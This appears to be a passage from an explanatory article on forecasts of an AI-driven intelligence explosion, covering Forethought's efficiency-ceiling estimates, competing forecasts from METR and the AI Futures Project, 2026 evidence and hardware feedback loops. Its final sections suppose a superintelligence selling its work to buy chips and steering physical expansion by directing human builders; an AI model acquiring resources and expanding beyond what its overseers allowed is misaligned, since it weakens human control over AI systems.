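Forethought found that requiring a fresh training run for each new system hardly changes the odds, partly because training runs can lengthen again if the loop slows. In a version where the initial jump builds up over five years, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from about 20 to about 30 percent, but that version also uses more favourable values for the returns and the ceiling.

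Forethought calls the work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the exact numbers. It also assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly well (an elasticity of substitution of 1). If the true elasticity is lower, the initial jump and the later progress would be smaller.

### The ceiling and the human brain

Forethought estimates that the best possible algorithms could be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient than those of the first AI that can do all AI research. One chip running them could do as much as a million to 10 quadrillion chips running that first AI's algorithms.

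Forethought's estimate starts from the human brain, which uses the equivalent of roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations to learn everything a person knows by adulthood. Forethought assumes that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 operations. If that researcher and a human are equally good at research, the human learns about 10,000 times as efficiently. Forethought widens this to between 100 and a million times because neither number is well known.

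If AI could learn as efficiently as people do, it could achieve a lot with little hardware. A thousand leading chips from 2023, running at 40 percent of their top speed, could do 10^24 operations in about a month but would need almost 800 years to do 10^28.

The brain isn't the limit either. Forethought lists several ways in which an ideal learner might beat it.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
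|---|---|
| Much more experience for a network of the brain's size | 10–100,000× |
| Spending a larger share of learning on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Escaping the brain's physical constraints, such as slow signals | 3–100× |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3–10× |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3–30× |
| Copies that share what they know directly, without language | 3–10× |

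These gains multiply to between about 10^4 and 10^14. Forethought cuts the upper figure to 10^10 because it looks extremely high and some of the gains may overlap. That cut seems about right. Gundlach and colleagues and Patel and Han tested improvements to language models together, and the combined gain was only about 70 percent as large, on a logarithmic scale, as the separate gains implied. Reducing the exponent 14 to 70 percent of its value gives about 10.

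The largest item is also one of the most doubtful. The Chinchilla rule for language models recommends about 20 pieces of training data for each parameter. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 moments of experience in 30 years, if each second counts as one. If the rule applied to brains, the brain would be hugely undertrained, but nobody knows whether it does, since brains and language models are designed very differently. Without this item, the list still gives a factor of roughly 10^3 to 10^9, though nearly all of that is guesswork.

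The figure for the brain also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If an AI system had to repeat much of that search, human learning would be a misleading standard. Forethought partly answers this in its own list, noting that the genome can hold only about 10^9 bits. Whatever evolution passed on has to fit into that space, so an efficient learning algorithm could be quite short, though finding it might still take an enormous amount of computation.

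Brains and chips also have different strengths. Evolution developed the brain's wiring and its learning method together, whereas a system on fixed hardware has to find algorithms that suit existing chips. Those chips are often limited by the time it takes to move data to and from memory, which a count of arithmetic operations leaves out.

Past gains are far smaller than those on the list. Forethought cites a hundredfold improvement in three years for GPT-2's level of performance and knows of no much larger gain over any period. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reaches a central figure of about 13 orders of magnitude, but it uses the same comparison with the brain, so the agreement adds little evidence. The comparison is a good reason to think that the ceiling is not close, but it is a poor guide to how far away the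 ceiling is and doesn't show how hard the remaining gains are to find.

### How a ceiling ends an accelerating loop

In the simulation, *r* falls steadily from its starting value, *r*₀, so the loop speeds up for only the first 1 − 1/*r*₀ of the distance to the ceiling, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Starting *r* | Share of the distance covered while accelerating | Efficiency gain by then, ceiling at 10^6 | Efficiency gain by then, ceiling at 10^11 |
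|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 10× | 70× |
| 2.4 | 58% | 3,200× | 2.6 million× |
| 3.6 | 72% | 22,000× | 88 million× |

Suppose weaker systems have improved efficiency a thousandfold by the time the first superintelligence appears, which is three of the 11 orders of magnitude in the median case. If *r* started at 1.2, it has fallen to about 0.87, and the superintelligence's own loop slows from the start, though the superintelligence may still make progress several times as fast as people did. If *r* started at 2.4, it has fallen only to about 1.7, and the loop keeps accelerating.

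The simulation assumes that *r* falls steadily, which Forethought says could be very wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse far from the ceiling, for example because the remaining gains need huge experiments, or they might stay high until progress is within a factor of ten of it. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that a superintelligence would discover a fundamentally different kind of AI.

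### Where other forecasters disagree

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses the growth model that separates capability from efficiency to forecast AI progress with chips and staff both fixed. In 49 percent of its simulations, progress keeps accelerating in the long run. Capability has probably been improving fast enough to sustain this, but efficiency is borderline, with a central return of 1.07 and a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than any other input. Acceleration continues in 85 percent of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency growth and in none of those with the slowest fifth. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so 49 percent is probably too high for a system that is short of chips.

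Even if the loop accelerates, it would do so very slowly at a return of 1.07. In the long run, each doubling of the total research done so far would raise the growth rate by only about 5 percent. An observer would probably mistake this for steady exponential growth.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, puts more weight on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a researcher in the group, says that a fast intelligence explosion would probably come from improvements in taste, and that researchers have hardly studied how quickly AI taste improves. His median estimate is that it would take two years to get from an AI that can do all of a company's coding to superintelligence, but he gives about a one in five chance that it takes ten years or more.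 Unlike Forethought's simulation, his forecast allows the supply of chips to keep growing.

In mid-2026 the group began simulating each leading model's training run, which lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast outcomes. Brendan, one of its forecasters, gives a 25 percent chance that unforeseen steps that must be done in order would stretch the time from automated coding to top-expert ability to at least six months.

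The sceptics mostly disagree about other inputs. Erdil and Barnett, whom Forethought cites, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. A shortage of compute for testing could impose that limit.

A simpler model from METR (2026) produces a slow rise with no sudden takeover by AI. Its author chose cautious assumptions and left out full coding automation and superhuman taste. Even so, in the median run AI does more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032, with compute growing throughout. In most runs, AI is between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient in 2035 as at the start. That is about a 2- to 6-fold gain each year for nine years, which is within the range of estimates for recent progress.

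In a pilot survey, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, to estimate the probability of a threefold acceleration before 2029. This meant that effective compute would grow as much within two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters. On the assumption that AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the two groups gave similar estimates of 20.5 and 18 percent, respectively.

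The superforecasters were doubtful partly because they didn't expect AI to become that good at research. But both they and the experts thought a threefold acceleration was unlikely even if AI beat people on month-long projects. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The medians are not robust, because only 18 people took part and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude.

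| Forecast | Input that matters most | What it implies for "gradual" |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's median case | Returns to research labour | Small steps, but four years of progress in one, slowing within months |
| *Efficiency vs Capability*, central estimate | Growth of efficiency | Acceleration too slow to notice at first |
| Lifland | Improvement in research taste | About two years to superintelligence, possibly more than ten |
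| Erdil and Barnett | How long the explosion lasts | A burst of less than a tenfold gain, then a fade |
| METR's simpler model | Growth of compute and automation | A rise over most of a decade |
| Superforecasters in METR's survey | Whether AI gets good enough at research | Probably no threefold speed-up before 2029 |

### What 2026 has tested

Events in 2026 have mainly tested forecasts of when AI would take over research, and most of those forecasts were too slow. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author's probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 rose from around 15 percent to just under 30 percent. In January, a METR employee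 made predictions for the year, but wrote a month later in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that those about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

The AI Futures Project estimates that events are moving at 70 to 90 percent of the pace described in the scenario *AI 2027*. Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development work at Anthropic that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August.

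It is not yet clear whether the threefold acceleration in METR's survey will happen. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, which suggests that the superforecasters' 8 percent forecast was too low. But that estimate covers one company for one year and uses a different baseline from the survey's, and Google DeepMind measured no speed-up over a similar period. AI has also matched or beaten skilled people on METR's shorter research tasks, but both groups of forecasters had expected that and said it would barely change their forecasts.

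Recent evidence on research taste favours the faster forecasts. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers, and Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how quickly taste improves. The inputs that matter most for a superintelligence are the returns after full automation and the distance to the ceiling. Nobody has tested either, and a lab can't do so while people still direct most of its work.

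### When the system can get more hardware

These forecasts change if the superintelligence can add chips. In the basic growth model, a loop with an *r* of 0.7 (λ of 0.7 and β of 1) loses about a fifth of its growth rate with each doubling of efficiency. A 35 percent larger stock of chips would make up the loss. If the stock grew by at least that much with every doubling, a loop that fades on fixed hardware would hold steady or accelerate.

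Selling the system's work is the quickest way to pay for more chips. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which has corresponded to a rough doubling of revenue. If spending on chips rose in proportion and chip prices stayed the same, the number of chips would also roughly double, far more than the 35 percent increase needed.

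That calculation is generous because revenue also grew for other reasons, such as companies using more of their chips to serve customers, and the group expects growth to slow. Chip supply also limits how much hardware money can buy. An owner can rent or buy existing chips within days or weeks, but after that it has to bid against other buyers for new ones.

A superintelligence could also design better chips. Forethought puts the chance that this loop would accelerate by itself at roughly 65 percent, compared with roughly 50 percent for the software loop, because past returns to hardware research were so high. The chip loop is much slower, however, because factories need many months to adopt the new technology and make enough chips to matter. Chip research also depends on physical experiments and on skills that specialists pass on in person, so AI will probably take it over later than software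 research.

Making more chips is slower still, because new factories take years to build. But the loop is strong once robots can do all the work, from mining to running the factories, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many more. Forethought puts the chance that this loop accelerates by itself at 80 percent, and the chance that all three loops together do so at about 90 percent. Lifland explains on AXRP that in *AI 2027*, software takes off in 2027, but the AI systems spend the next two years on physical expansion, at first by directing human builders.

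These routes also raise the limit on how far the loop could run. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of chips could improve by about six orders of magnitude before reaching Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Only about two of the six are available with present chip technology. Chip production could grow by about five more orders of magnitude. They suppose that AI's share of the world's electricity, at most 0.3 percent when they wrote, could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could raise total energy supply about 3,000-fold.

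The delays would make progress uneven. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and *r* is 0.7. After a year on fixed hardware, a doubling takes almost four months. If a large delivery then gives the system ten times as many chips, the next doubling takes about three weeks, and progress starts to slow again. Forethought describes a similar "bumpy" scenario, in which software quickly improves by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and the hardware loops start later.

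In its gradual scenario, the combined feedback from software and chip design is too weak to accelerate progress. Growth starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up only as robots build more factories, but it eventually becomes extremely fast because the limits on physical expansion are so far away. Two AI Futures Project forecasters shorten their own estimates to account for hardware. Brendan thinks that including hardware would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to go from automating coding to matching top experts in nearly every field.
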